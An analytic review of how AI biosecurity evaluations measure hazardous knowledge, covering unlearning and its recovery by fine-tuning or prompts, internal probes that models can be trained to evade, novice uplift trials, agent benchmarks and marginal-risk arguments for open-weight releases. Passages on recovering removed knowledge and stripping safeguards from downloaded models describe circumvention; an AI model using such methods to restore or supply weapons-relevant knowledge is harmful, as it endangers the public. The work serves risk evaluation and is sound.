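Fan and colleagues used a separate model to judge whether written answers to the whole WMDP biology test contained the correct answer. The original model's answers did 70% of the time, compared with 16% for RMU and 2% for NPO, although the two unlearned models had almost the same multiple-choice scores. NPO also did much more damage to the model's ability to write answers on other subjects. Its lower score therefore doesn't necessarily show that it removed more knowledge, because a model that produces gibberish will fail any written test.

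Direct questions can also miss knowledge that a model still has. A model might no longer answer "which organism makes dough rise?" but still explain correctly why dough stays flat when the yeast is dead. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) found that, for most models and methods, questions requiring several steps of reasoning recovered more unlearned facts than direct questions did. Unlearning often uses only one format in training, as *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) points out, so its effects may not carry over to other formats. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that standard unlearning mainly suppressed the usual wording of an answer and left the key fact largely intact.

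### Whether a recovered score proves that knowledge remained

One RMU model scored 64.4% on WMDP's biology part before unlearning, 29.9% after it, and 62.4% after brief further training on material that the method was supposed to preserve. The model may have kept the hazardous knowledge throughout, but the rise in its score does not prove it.

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, describe this result but warn that such recoveries can mislead. They trained a small model, Phi-1.5, on multiple-choice questions about some fictitious authors and tested it on questions about others. Its score rose markedly, even though the model was built before these authors were invented and could not have learned about them beforehand. The training had probably taught it patterns in how people write such questions, which is another form of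 shortcut.

Prompts can add information too. Feng and colleagues constructed a piece of text using a copy of a small model that had memorized the WMDP biology answers. Placing this text before each question raised the score of the original model, which had not undergone unlearning, from 39.9% to 53.8%. Some of this increase probably came from information in the prompt, although it looks like recovered knowledge.

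Scores also depend on the scoring method. With a similar prompt, an unlearned model scored 53.9% when the researchers took its most probable letter, but only 26.3% when they checked the answer it wrote. Recognizing an answer is easier than producing it, so the model may have had partial knowledge. The prompt may also have helped it pick letters without restoring any knowledge of biology.

The best control is to give the same prompts or training to a model that never learned the material. Any improvement in that model comes from the procedure, so only a larger improvement in the model being tested is evidence of retained knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* used its filtered models as this control, which makes the circuit-broken model's recovery there convincing. The RMU result would be stronger with a similar comparison, although a jump of more than 30 points after so little training is hard to explain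 by test-taking skill alone.

### Looking for knowledge inside the model

Some researchers look for knowledge in a model's internal states instead of its answers. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, adapted a forensic test in which examiners show a suspect the true detail of a crime among false ones and look for a stronger reaction to the true one. Using questions that the model answers correctly, the method calculates the average difference between the model's internal state at the right option and at the wrong ones. For a new question, it selects the option where the internal state lies farthest in that direction.

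On a circuit-broken version of the open model Gemma 2 9B, the method found the right option about 90% of the time on questions whose answers the model knew but did not give, compared with about 30% on questions it had never known. With RMU, the method's success rate fell from 85% to 39%, close to the 35% for unknown questions. This suggests that circuit breaking hid the knowledge, while RMU removed it, at least from where the method could find it.

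Dingeto does not claim that a model could never relearn what RMU removed. The method also can't distinguish erased knowledge from knowledge the model never had, and a model can be trained to evade it.

In *Measure, Don't Optimize*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 398 public models that had learned facts about fictitious authors and then undergone unlearning. When a model's answer did not give an author's name, they looked for traces of the name inside the model. Traces were more common in 85% of the models than in a comparison model that had never learned about those authors. In the median model, unlearning had closed less than a third of the gap between the original model and the comparison model.

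Results varied greatly even within a single method. Song and colleagues trained the models again on facts about some of the forgotten authors and tested them on facts about the others. One group of RMU models recovered none of the tested facts, while another recovered about 70%. Whether RMU removes knowledge seems to depend on how researchers apply it, which may explain why they disagree. These percentages may not hold for hazardous knowledge, because facts learned in brief extra training may be easier or harder to remove than biology learned from thousands of papers.

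Models with more internal traces of the knowledge generally recovered it faster. But among models that had passed the standard test of forgetting, the traces only weakly predicted how much knowledge would return, and they could not be used to predict which facts would. Traces are therefore more useful for warning that knowledge may return than for proving that a model is safe.

The traces left by unlearning also become less useful once a developer trains a model to remove them. When Song and colleagues added trace removal to the unlearning process, the measured traces fell by about a fifth, but the share of facts that returned after further training rose from 28% to 39%.

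## Whether a knowledge score shows what a model can help someone do

Even a test free of artifacts would measure only which questions a model can answer, not what happens when someone uses the answers. There are arguments on both sides about whether such a score overstates or understates what a model can help someone do.

One concern is that the score will overstate how much a model can help, because answering a question is easier than doing the task. For example, an exam question about a collapsed loaf of bread already contains the relevant facts in the right vocabulary. A beginner with a real loaf has to notice those facts, describe them, recognize bad advice and shape the next loaf by hand. Mistakes also add up over a long procedure. If a model's advice is right 90% of the time at each of ten steps, and one wrong step ruins the bread, the whole procedure works only about 35% of the time.

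The score could also understate capability, because most knowledge tests give a model one attempt at a short question, without the search engines, software and time that a real user could add. Repeated attempts alone can make a big difference. Five tries at the ten-step recipe would produce at least one good loaf 88% of the time if the tries were independent. But they may not be, since a model that always recommends the wrong flour will ruin every loaf.

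A low average score can also hide a dangerous strength. In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025) describe a hypothetical model that fails three-quarters of a test's questions, but whose correct answers add up to fairly complete instructions for one task. Similarly, knowing the answers to 25 of 100 baking questions is much more useful if all 25 are about sourdough than if each is about a different bread. An evaluator can check for this with little effort by grouping questions by task and reporting a score for each group.

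### Novices with models on computer-based tests

OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on VCT in 2025, while expert virologists average about 22%. That put it ahead of 94% of the experts, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The 56.4% in Reflection AI's later comparison, on text-only questions, is higher still. METR notes that models now beat experts on most such tests, so companies can no longer use worse-than-expert scores as evidence that a model isn't dangerous.

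A model that outscores experts may still be unable to raise a beginner to their level. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* tested this by giving 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks. They worked either with access to language models or with only the internet. Ten people without science backgrounds took the written tests, switching conditions between tasks. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and each typically did one long computer task in a single condition. Those with model access could consult several models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

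Access to models raised novices' average accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The paper says assisted novices were 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure appears to be a ratio of odds. The ratio of the percentages is roughly 3.5. The gain was larger on VCT, where accuracy rose from 5.1% to 27.7%, above the experts' 22.2%. The assisted novices' answers were also closer to the full set of correct statements, so the gain did not depend on VCT's all-or-nothing scoring.

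Even so, the assisted novices' 27.7% is far below the 43.8% that o3 scored by itself. The novices worked on only 60 questions, so the two figures come from different selections, but there was a similar gap in molecular biology, where assisted novices scored 25.3% and models alone scored 49.2%. On human pathogens, the novices only matched the models' average of about 41%. They did beat the best model on Humanity's Last Exam, by 27.8% to 21.1%, but a few participants had found questions from that exam posted in full online, so this is weak evidence that people add something to the models' answers.

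A novice who copied o3's answers to the VCT questions would probably have done better than the real participants. Most participants (83%) tried to check what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. When assisted participants reported complete confidence in an answer, they were right only about 45% of the time. In the paper, participants who deferred more to the models tended to score better.

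For these users, a model's VCT score overstated the help they got, even though they only had to answer test questions and did no lab work. The gap would be smaller if users learned when to trust a model, or if they let it answer alone. Its size is uncertain because only ten people took the written tests.

How much a model helps also depends on what other resources people have. On one long virology problem, the researchers gave novices with and without models the scientific paper that contained most of what they needed. Those with models scored 53.4% and those without scored 58.2%, which is not a meaningful difference.

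### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public test of whether models help with physical lab work, a randomized trial by the research organization Active Site. In the trial, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked alone on standard techniques for eight weeks. They practiced pipetting, grew human cells, joined pieces of DNA, produced a harmless virus used in gene therapy and measured RNA. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet.

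All participants first received four hours of training in using language models. The models ran without the safety classifiers that would normally block some requests, so these cannot explain a weak result. Participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions and could attempt each task as often as they liked. They had no other instruction except safety training, and had to work out which materials to request. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from.

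The trial's three core tasks were growing cells, joining DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 participants with models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). Models seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8% of the assisted group and 55.3% of the other group succeeded. That difference fell just short of statistical significance. It was significant among people who attended nearly every session, but this was one of many comparisons.

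The trial found no significant uplift, but it could easily have missed a moderate one. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

The researchers also combined all five tasks in an analysis designed after the trial, and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The best guess is therefore a modest benefit, though a slight handicap is possible and a fivefold benefit for people like these is very unlikely. The assisted group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step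 has already passed the earlier ones.

Forecasters who knew the models' test scores had expected more than the trial found. In a forecasting study run alongside the trial, subject-matter experts and people with strong forecasting records predicted that 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the assisted group would complete the core tasks. According to METR, the actual result led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat.

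The participants may not have used the models well. Four in ten of those with model access never uploaded a photograph, although a picture of sickly cells could give a model useful information. Yet people who used the models more, or uploaded more images, were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which makes sense for skills that are easier to learn by watching than by reading. METR stresses that such a trial measures a model together with its users' skill with it. Results might improve with more practiced users, or with software that other people later build around a model.

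### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

One interpretation of the trial was that a lack of tacit knowledge, which comes only from practice, held participants back. If so, better answers from models would not help much. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), from a joint SecureBio and RAND project, tested this interpretation using the assisted group's laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models.

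They focused on the DNA-joining task. Before doing any bench work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied collection and a suitable method for joining them. A model could solve this problem entirely on a computer. Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of those requests as correct. Only 12 people, or 21% of the 56, went on to make the right product, so most failures appeared to happen at the bench.

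However, many of the 56 had also requested wrong pieces. The notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt and another four used the wrong method, so 31 people had a plan that was bound to fail. Of the other 29, whose plans could have worked, 12 (41%) succeeded and 17 failed.

The 41% probably overstates how well the other 31 would have done with the right plan, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. A bad plan also doesn't always mean that a model gave bad advice, since some participants may have asked unclear questions or ignored a good answer. Still, lack of practical skill was not the only obstacle, because Rodriguez and colleagues found frequent errors in the models' advice. Hong and colleagues had already reported that models often produced incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials.

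The models' high test scores had made such errors easy to overlook. On VCT, o3 outscored 94% of experts but still failed more than half of the questions. In addition, VCT tests troubleshooting of virology experiments, while the serious mistakes in the trial were in analyzing DNA sequences. This mismatch is only part of the explanation, because the researchers had also considered scores on a test of planning this kind of DNA work when they chose which models to offer. Another likely reason is that experts write the test questions and include the details needed to answer them, whereas a novice may leave out a necessary detail and then not notice that the answer is wrong.

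Participants could try as often as they liked, but 31 of them still ended with a plan that could not work. More attempts did little to help these participants without a way to find out what had gone wrong.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and cope much better with poorly written questions. If all 60 people who requested materials had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 would have completed the DNA task instead of 12. This estimate is optimistic and covers only one task, and better advice in a computer test does not guarantee better results in the lab. Still, this evidence is a good reason not to assume that a trial of newer models would find as little uplift.

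The result is therefore much better evidence about untrained people using mid-2025 models than about people using today's models. The delay is hard to avoid, since four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. The trial also cost $1.9 million, which METR compares with an estimated $0.4 million for creating VCT. METR proposes running trials about twice a year and using them to check what the quicker benchmark scores mean. The proposal assumes that developers can tighten safeguards after release, but they cannot reliably do so once people have downloaded a model.

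### Models that use tools

A model can also act as an agent, meaning that it runs software, looks at the results and decides what to do next. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) introduced three biology tasks for agents. In one, the agent writes code that makes a laboratory robot join pieces of DNA. In another, it designs pieces that will fit together into a longer sequence. The third task is more sensitive.

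In this kind of test, a program checks the agent's finished work, for example by testing whether the code runs and moves the right volumes of liquid. The agent can't pass by recognizing the best of four options, and it can use tools to find and fix its mistakes. The test therefore avoids most shortcuts and includes some of the help that a knowledge test leaves out.

All eight models tested did better than the median human expert on all three tasks. The experts averaged 20% on the robot task and 33% on the DNA design task, with up to five hours for each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got perfect scores on the robot task in all ten runs. Claude Opus 4.6 had a perfect score on the design task after correction for refusals, but it refused more than half of the attempts, so that result rests on much less evidence.

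The comparison with experts needs care because only 9 to 13 experts attempted each task, and some lost marks through programming errors. A biologist who struggles to write code for a robot may be excellent at doing the same work by hand.

Liu and colleagues also tried the robot task in a real laboratory. They gave OpenAI's o4-mini-high the instructions for a commercial kit and photographs of the robot's layout. When the model's code produced an error, a person passed the error message back without suggesting a solution. All three experiments produced the intended DNA, a higher success rate than the model had achieved in simulation. Liu and colleagues suspect that the model did not always check its work thoroughly in simulation, whereas in the laboratory a person kept returning errors until the code ran.

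In this case the computer test understated what the model could do with a little help. But three successes in three attempts are weak evidence of reliability, since they are consistent with a true success rate as low as about 37%. The human assistant also supplied accurate information about the materials. In Active Site's trial, where a version of o4-mini was also available, novices had to choose the pieces of DNA themselves and often chose wrongly. How much a model can help seems to depend heavily on how much of the problem someone has already defined for it.

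Other tests with tools have been less favorable to the models. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, a RAND study by Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), asked seven models which specialized biology software suited a given function. Many scored around 80%, but all seven did worse when the questions described a realistic scenario and the model had to work out which function it needed. Refusals explain some of the drop, though models that answered nearly everything also did noticeably worse. The scenario questions may have been harder in other ways, so the drop does not measure exactly how much the simpler questions overstated ability.

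Lee and colleagues then had the models operate two of the tools. Most failed at least some of the time, and many failures came from mishandling data or from errors in working without supervision. Adding biological detail to the instructions did not reliably help. A model can therefore know the right tool and still fail to use it.

In *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute tested whether agents can re-create published biology software from limited information. A model could answer questions about a paper describing such software perfectly and still be unable to build the software.

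### How far the results are from real-world risk

Benchmarks, agent tests and human trials each cover only part of what would determine actual harm. Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, reviews work on all three to examine how far evaluations of AI models are from estimating real-world risk. Refusals are one practical part of that gap. When Turner used AI agents to check the review's facts, nearly every model refused some of the work because of its subject. By contrast, about 90% of the assisted participants in the computer-based study gave no sign of difficulty with safeguards. The help a user can get from a model therefore depends on the version and the request as well as on the model's knowledge.

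Even a precise measurement of uplift would not directly give a probability of harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that if a future version of Active Site's trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as high. This estimate is only a judgment, but it shows that they did not expect risk to rise in proportion to laboratory success.

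The danger could be greater than scores suggest because of what current tests leave out. Most evaluations cover the design and production of a pathogen, and in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, a SecureBio researcher says the operational side is less well understood. Ackerman and colleagues also argue that tests neglect non-biological tasks and people with modest skills, who may seek simpler help than the questions cover. But obstacles outside the tests can also make the danger smaller. Active Site's participants had a fully equipped laboratory, which a real novice would first have to obtain.

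Researchers also disagree about how much protection inexperience provides. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that biosecurity professionals risk relying on it too heavily, because the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports their argument, since more than half of the novices without models taught themselves to grow cells, which its researchers had expected to be difficult. But about 94% of participants in both groups failed to complete the three core tasks in eight weeks, despite having the equipment and materials. Inexperience was a substantial barrier in that setting, although someone with more time, prior training or a skilled partner might not face it.

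Human trials mostly support the view that knowledge scores overstate capability. The evidence is strongest for novices who must decide what to ask and whether to believe the answer. The errors that Rodriguez and colleagues found support the same view of the 2025 models, but they also report improvement, so the laboratory trial may now understate how much models can help. ABC-Bench is evidence that short questions without tools can understate capability, especially when someone defines the task well and gives the model clear feedback. The RAND study shows that a model with access to tools may not use them reliably.

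All of these studies used models that were among the strongest available at the time, so they provide little evidence about whether a model with a low knowledge score could still help a skilled person with good tools. An evaluator needs to know this before treating a low score as reassuring.

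## Comparing a new model with models already available

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond that of models and information already available. A library with twelve good books on bread changes little for its readers by adding a thirteenth. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, use similar reasoning to justify a release:

1. Comparable models are already public.
2. The new model scores no higher than they do on tests of dangerous knowledge.
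3. A model that scores no higher gives people little help that they couldn't already get.

If these premises hold, the release adds little risk, and the developer doesn't have to work out how dangerous the existing models are, which is a big practical advantage. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that absolute risk is hard to estimate because catastrophes are rare and depend on circumstances, but that evaluators can often compare two models meaningfully.

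*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists safety research, outside scrutiny and private use on local computers among the benefits of open models. If equally capable models remain available for download, a developer that withholds its own gives up these benefits and gains little protection.

### How artifacts affect the comparison

There is some evidence that new open models have close equivalents. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management of Open-Weight Frontier Models* (2026) cites OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b before its release in August 2025. On practical biology knowledge, the model scored only 1.2 points below OpenAI's best closed model, and two other open models did about as well.

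Similar scores don't guarantee similar knowledge, though. Suppose an older model correctly answers 40% of the questions on a baking test from general knowledge of baking, and another 15% only because it memorized the answers when the test appeared in its training data. It will tie with a new model that correctly answers 55% from general knowledge and was not trained on the test. An evaluator would conclude that the new model adds nothing, although its knowledge of baking is considerably greater. In a comparison, errors that raise the older models' scores are therefore as dangerous as errors that lower the new model's score.

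Errors that affect every model alike are less of a problem because they don't change the ranking. However, shortcuts that every model can use do shrink the gaps between scores. This doesn't undermine a finding that the new model is behind, since it is even further behind than it appears, but it hides part of the new model's lead if it is ahead.

Errors can reverse the ranking if they affect one model more than the others, for example because of its refusals or the way it writes answers. Even without such errors, the order may depend on the scoring rule. On one ABC-Bench task, Reflection AI's Beam ranked eleventh of 13 models by average score, but fifth when only the best of three attempts counted. The best attempt is a better measure of what a model can provide to a persistent user who can recognize a good answer.

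### Beam's scores and their sampling error

Reflection AI made Beam available for download on October 16, 2026 (Deutscher, *Reflection AI open-sources Beam's weights, post-training recipes*, 2026), and Beam's technical report followed in November. Reflection AI rated Beam "Limited" for both biological and chemical risk. This rating means that a model does not materially shift the balance between offense and defense, and does not materially expand threats relative to comparable open models. A model could receive that rating even if it and all 12 comparison models were dangerous.

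Beam had the highest score on SecureBio's test of practical knowledge about human pathogens, so the claim that it scores no higher than existing models is, strictly speaking, false. But it led by only one answer out of 300. Each model answered the 100 questions three times. Beam got 183 answers right (61%), GLM-5.2 got 182, and Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen 3.8 Max got 180 each.

Sampling error is the chance difference between a model's score on these particular questions and the score it would get on a very large set of similar ones. For a score p on n questions, the standard error is

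√(p(1 − p) / n)

and the usual 95% margin is 1.96 times that. Beam's 62.4% on WMDP's 408 chemistry questions has a margin of about ±4.7 points. For 61% on 100 questions, the margin is about ±9.6. Repeating the questions reduces the error from a model varying its answers, but not the error from having only 100 questions. Meta ran the pathogen test seven times on each of four models and still estimated margins of ±7.8 to ±8.8 points.

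The difference between two models' scores has a larger margin of error than either score alone. That margin is about 6.6 points for two models near 62% on the chemistry test, and 13.5 points for two near 61% on the pathogen test. These figures treat the two results as independent. Because the models answer the same questions, an evaluator can compare them question by question and usually get a smaller margin. If exactly one of the two models was right on 30 of the 100 pathogen questions, the margin would be about 10.7 points.

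The top five models on the pathogen test are therefore statistically tied, but their knowledge may still differ. Beam could be several points better than the others, and the test would probably not show it.

Guessing narrows the gap between two models' scores, so the gap in knowledge that a test can miss is larger than the gap in scores it can miss. The table shows how much two models' knowledge of the chemistry answers must differ before their expected scores differ by 6.6 points. This difference in knowledge is 6.6 points divided by (1 − s − g), where g is the guess rate and s is the loss rate.

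| Guess rate (g) | No losses (s = 0) | One known answer in ten lost (s = 0.10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 7.8 points | 8.9 points |
| 0.25 | 8.9 points | 10.2 points |
| 0.46 | 12.3 points | 15.1 points |

The test would still miss gaps of exactly these sizes about half the time. With no losses, the knowledge gap would have to be about 13 points at a guess rate of 0.25, or 18 points at 0.46, for the test to detect it 80% of the time. The 0.46 rate comes from always choosing the longest option in WMDP's biology part, and the chemistry part may have weaker or stronger cues.

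These hidden gaps are not a serious problem for the chemistry comparison because Beam is so far behind the leader, GLM-5.3. Scores ranged from 58.6% to 78.2%, and GLM-5.3 scored 15.8 points higher than Beam, well beyond the sampling error of about 6 points. If models guess blindly when they don't know the answer, that difference implies a knowledge gap of 21 points.

Reflection's scoring method did not let the models reason, which may have lowered Beam's score more than the others'. For Beam to know as much as GLM-5.3, the method would have had to make Beam miss about 22% of the answers it knew while making GLM-5.3 miss none, again assuming blind guessing. That is possible, but it would be a large difference. Even then, Beam would only have matched a model people could already download.

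There is therefore fairly good evidence that Beam adds little to the chemistry knowledge available from other open models. But Reflection also says Beam's chemistry knowledge is at the level of general, publicly available science. The ranking can't show that, because a model that ranks near the bottom of a group of capable models may still be very capable.

For biology, the four knowledge tests together are more informative than the pathogen test alone. Kimi K3 scored about 10 points higher than Beam on both molecular biology and World-Class Biology, and the two models were within two points on the other two tests. When the tests are weighted by their number of questions (503 in total), Kimi K3 averages about 55% and Beam about 50%. The margin of error on that difference is roughly 6 points, so Beam is unlikely to be more than slightly ahead overall. The average could still hide a lead for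 Beam on the pathogen questions, which are probably the most relevant to weapons.

### What Beam's uplift trial can rule out

Reflection also ran a small trial of how much Beam helps people. Twenty participants without a scientific education had five hours to write a laboratory plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. Ten used a pre-release version of Beam and ten used Kimi K3, and none knew which model they had. An expert marked their work against 14 weighted criteria, but nobody tested the plans in a laboratory.

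The mean score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi K3 users scored zero, so both medians were zero. One Kimi K3 user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Without that user, the Kimi K3 mean falls to about 1.1.

This is weak evidence that Beam helps less than Kimi K3. If the same three people would have scored above zero with either model, random assignment would put at least two of them in the Kimi K3 group half the time. Refusals may also have lowered the Beam group's scores. On BioTIER, Beam refused high-risk biology requests far more often than Kimi K3, which refused at most 35.9% of them. Refusals protect against ordinary misuse, but Tse and colleagues warn that malicious users can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model. To cover such users, a comparison would have to test both models without their refusals.

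The trial had no group working without AI, so it did not directly measure how much either model improved on other resources. This matters little for the 17 people who scored zero, because zero was the lowest possible score and neither model can have raised it. It matters more for the person who scored 56, who might also have done well using the internet.

Reflection acknowledges that the study is small and its results are not statistically significant, but concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift. That seems right for most novices working for five hours. If half of them could match the best Kimi K3 user's score when using Beam, the chance that none of ten would do so is about 0.1%.

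A rare but large benefit is much harder to exclude. If Beam enabled one novice in ten to reach that level, a group of ten would still contain no such person 35% of the time. At one in five, the chance is 11%. The trial therefore can't settle whether Beam greatly helps a few people, which is the most important question because misuse by a few could do great harm. Its results also can't be extended to trained biologists or to people who have more than an afternoon.

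### Code World Model

Meta made a similar argument for its Code World Model, but with stronger evidence that the new model was behind. Code World Model scored lowest of the four open models on all eight measures: the biology and chemistry parts of WMDP, three SecureBio tests, and three scores from Meta's private biology tests. On seven of the eight, its gap to the best comparison model was larger than the sampling error.

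Chance could explain Code World Model coming last on one test, but it is unlikely to explain it coming last on all eight. If all four models were equally capable and the results were independent, any given model would come last on all eight about once in 65,000 comparisons. An artifact specific to Code World Model could still lower every score. But to hide a tie with gpt-oss-120b on the Virology Capabilities Test, where Code World Model scored 23.8% and gpt-oss-120b scored 40.7%, the artifact would have had to make Code World Model miss more than 40% of the questions it would otherwise have answered correctly. That is implausible, because the model refused none of the test's questions and Meta repaired its badly formatted answers.

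On BioLP-Bench, a test of finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, Meta's Code World Model scored 17.7%, ahead of two of the three comparison models but clearly behind gpt-oss-120b, at 25.0%. So Meta's phrase "at or below the level of other open-source models" does not mean that the model was always last. One better model is enough for the marginal-risk argument, because a better model that people can already download makes the new one less useful. But Meta's conclusion then depends heavily on gpt-oss-120b being a fair substitute.

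Meta did not test what a malicious user could achieve by training the models further, because it assumed such a user would not be an expert in developing language models. If Code World Model gained more from further training than gpt-oss-120b did, the ranking before training would be a poor guide to how the models compare afterwards.

A developer also has some room to favor its own model when choosing which models to compare it with. Under its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta identifies comparable models as a reference class at an early stage. Choosing them before seeing any scores makes it harder to pick a convenient set later.

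### When equal scores still mean added risk

Even if a perfect test showed that a new model and an existing one were equally knowledgeable, releasing the new one could still add risk. Williams and colleagues examine this issue for companies that weaken their safeguards after a competitor releases a less protected model. They identify three conditions for the risk of misuse to stay the same: malicious users must know about the existing model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. The same conditions apply to the release of a new open model.

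Knowledge tests don't measure whether people know about a model or how easily they can use it. Someone may use a well-known model without realizing that an obscure one would be more helpful. Running costs also differ. Reflection says that Beam needs three to four times less computation than many models of its class, and Code World Model is one-fifteenth the size of Qwen3-Coder, one of the models in Meta's comparison. A new model that has the same score as an older one but runs on cheaper equipment may make the same knowledge available to more people. This matters less if those people can already use the older model cheaply through an online service, although a service can monitor and block its users.

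Two models can also be more useful together than either alone. If two models each score 61% on the pathogen test, at least one will be right on about 85% of the questions if their errors are unrelated, but on only 61% if they succeed on exactly the same questions. The real overlap is probably somewhere in between, and a user would still have to recognize the right answer when the models disagree.

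Developers could check this with results they already have. For example, Reflection could report how many questions Beam answered correctly that none of the other 12 models did. A model with several such answers may contribute something new even if its total score is unremarkable. A few would occur by chance, so the developer should rerun those questions before drawing conclusions.

Williams and colleagues question whether malicious users would know about the existing model and could easily switch, and think these users would probably gain something from combining models. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), it is also unclear how much risk open models add compared with closed ones. These doubts weaken the inference that a new model adds little risk if it scores the same as an existing one, but they don't show that the added risk is large.

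### How small increases add up

A more serious objection is that releases that each add little risk can add a great deal together. Suppose each new model would score 3 points higher on the pathogen test than the best one before it. A 100-question test would be unlikely to detect any one of these increases. After five releases, the best available model would score 15 points higher, even though every developer could truthfully have reported no significant difference.

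Scores have risen considerably between the two companies' comparisons:

| Test | Best open model in Meta's report | Best open model in Reflection's report |
|---|---|---|
| Human pathogens | 48.1% | 61.0% |
| Molecular biology | 47.4% | 59.3% |
| Virology, text-only | 40.7% | 56.4% |

These are rough measures of progress, because Meta's comparison models dated from 2025 and some tests changed between versions. But they show how much a new model's standing depends on the models it is compared with. A model scoring 55% on the pathogen test would have led Meta's comparison by almost 7 points but trailed the leaders in Reflection's.

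Williams and colleagues call this gradual accumulation a "boiling frog" dynamic and also warn of a race to the bottom, in which the least careful developer sets the standard for everyone else. They compare the accumulation to the case of a worker who develops a fatal disease after exposure to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough. Each mine's owner could argue that better protection there would have made no difference, but courts in some jurisdictions would still hold all the owners liable.

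OpenAI's safety framework is meant to limit how far competition lowers safety standards. As of October 2025, it let OpenAI relax safeguards in response to a less careful competitor only if this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI also had to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. This rule would slow a decline in standards, but several companies could still keep weakening their safeguards in response to one another.

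A fixed baseline, such as the models available in 2023, would show the accumulated change. It would not help a developer decide how to respond, because withholding one more model does little good when equally capable ones are already public. The marginal comparison is better for decisions about a single release, and the fixed baseline is better when governments or the whole industry decide how much total risk to accept.

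Errors in these comparisons are especially serious for open models because a developer can't recall a model that people have downloaded. Tse and colleagues argue that open models therefore need more conservative capability thresholds, in a framework written partly by Z.AI, the developer of the GLM models. A tie on 100 questions is weak evidence for a permanent decision. To measure the difference between two models near 61% to within 5 points, an evaluator would need about 730 questions, or about 460 if they compared the models question by question and exactly one model was right on 30% of the questions.

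## How to weigh a flawed score in a deployment decision

A developer deciding whether to release a model must choose how strong its safeguards should be, usually with a test score that some artifacts may have raised and others lowered. The right choice depends on how likely it seemed before the test that the model was dangerous, how often the test errs in each direction, and how bad each kind of mistake would be.

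### What developers do when tests are inconclusive

Anthropic said it activated ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 in 2025 as a precaution, because it could no longer rule out the danger. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) describes this as a continuing problem. Anthropic's models pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't establish that the risk is high. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity" and applies safeguards when a model is in it. It adds that this uncertainty gave it only a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.

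Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the known-weapons threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage. It crosses the novel-weapons threshold if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the world's few leading specialists to develop and deploy a new weapon. The baseline for that comparison is a world with only the best AI models of 2023, so it doesn't shift as newer models come out.

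Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. This lets the company discount a test that turns out to be faulty, but it also keeps outsiders from knowing in advance what result would count as crossing the threshold.

Anthropic has added safeguards before concluding that a model crossed a threshold. According to the essay *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, the company judged that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had crossed the known-weapons threshold but not the novel-weapons one, and introduced protections against both dangers. The Western Journal's *Anthropic Says It Stopped Foreign 'Bad Actors' from Using Claude AI* (2026) reports the company's explanation that its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but that for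 current models "we cannot make that same assurance."

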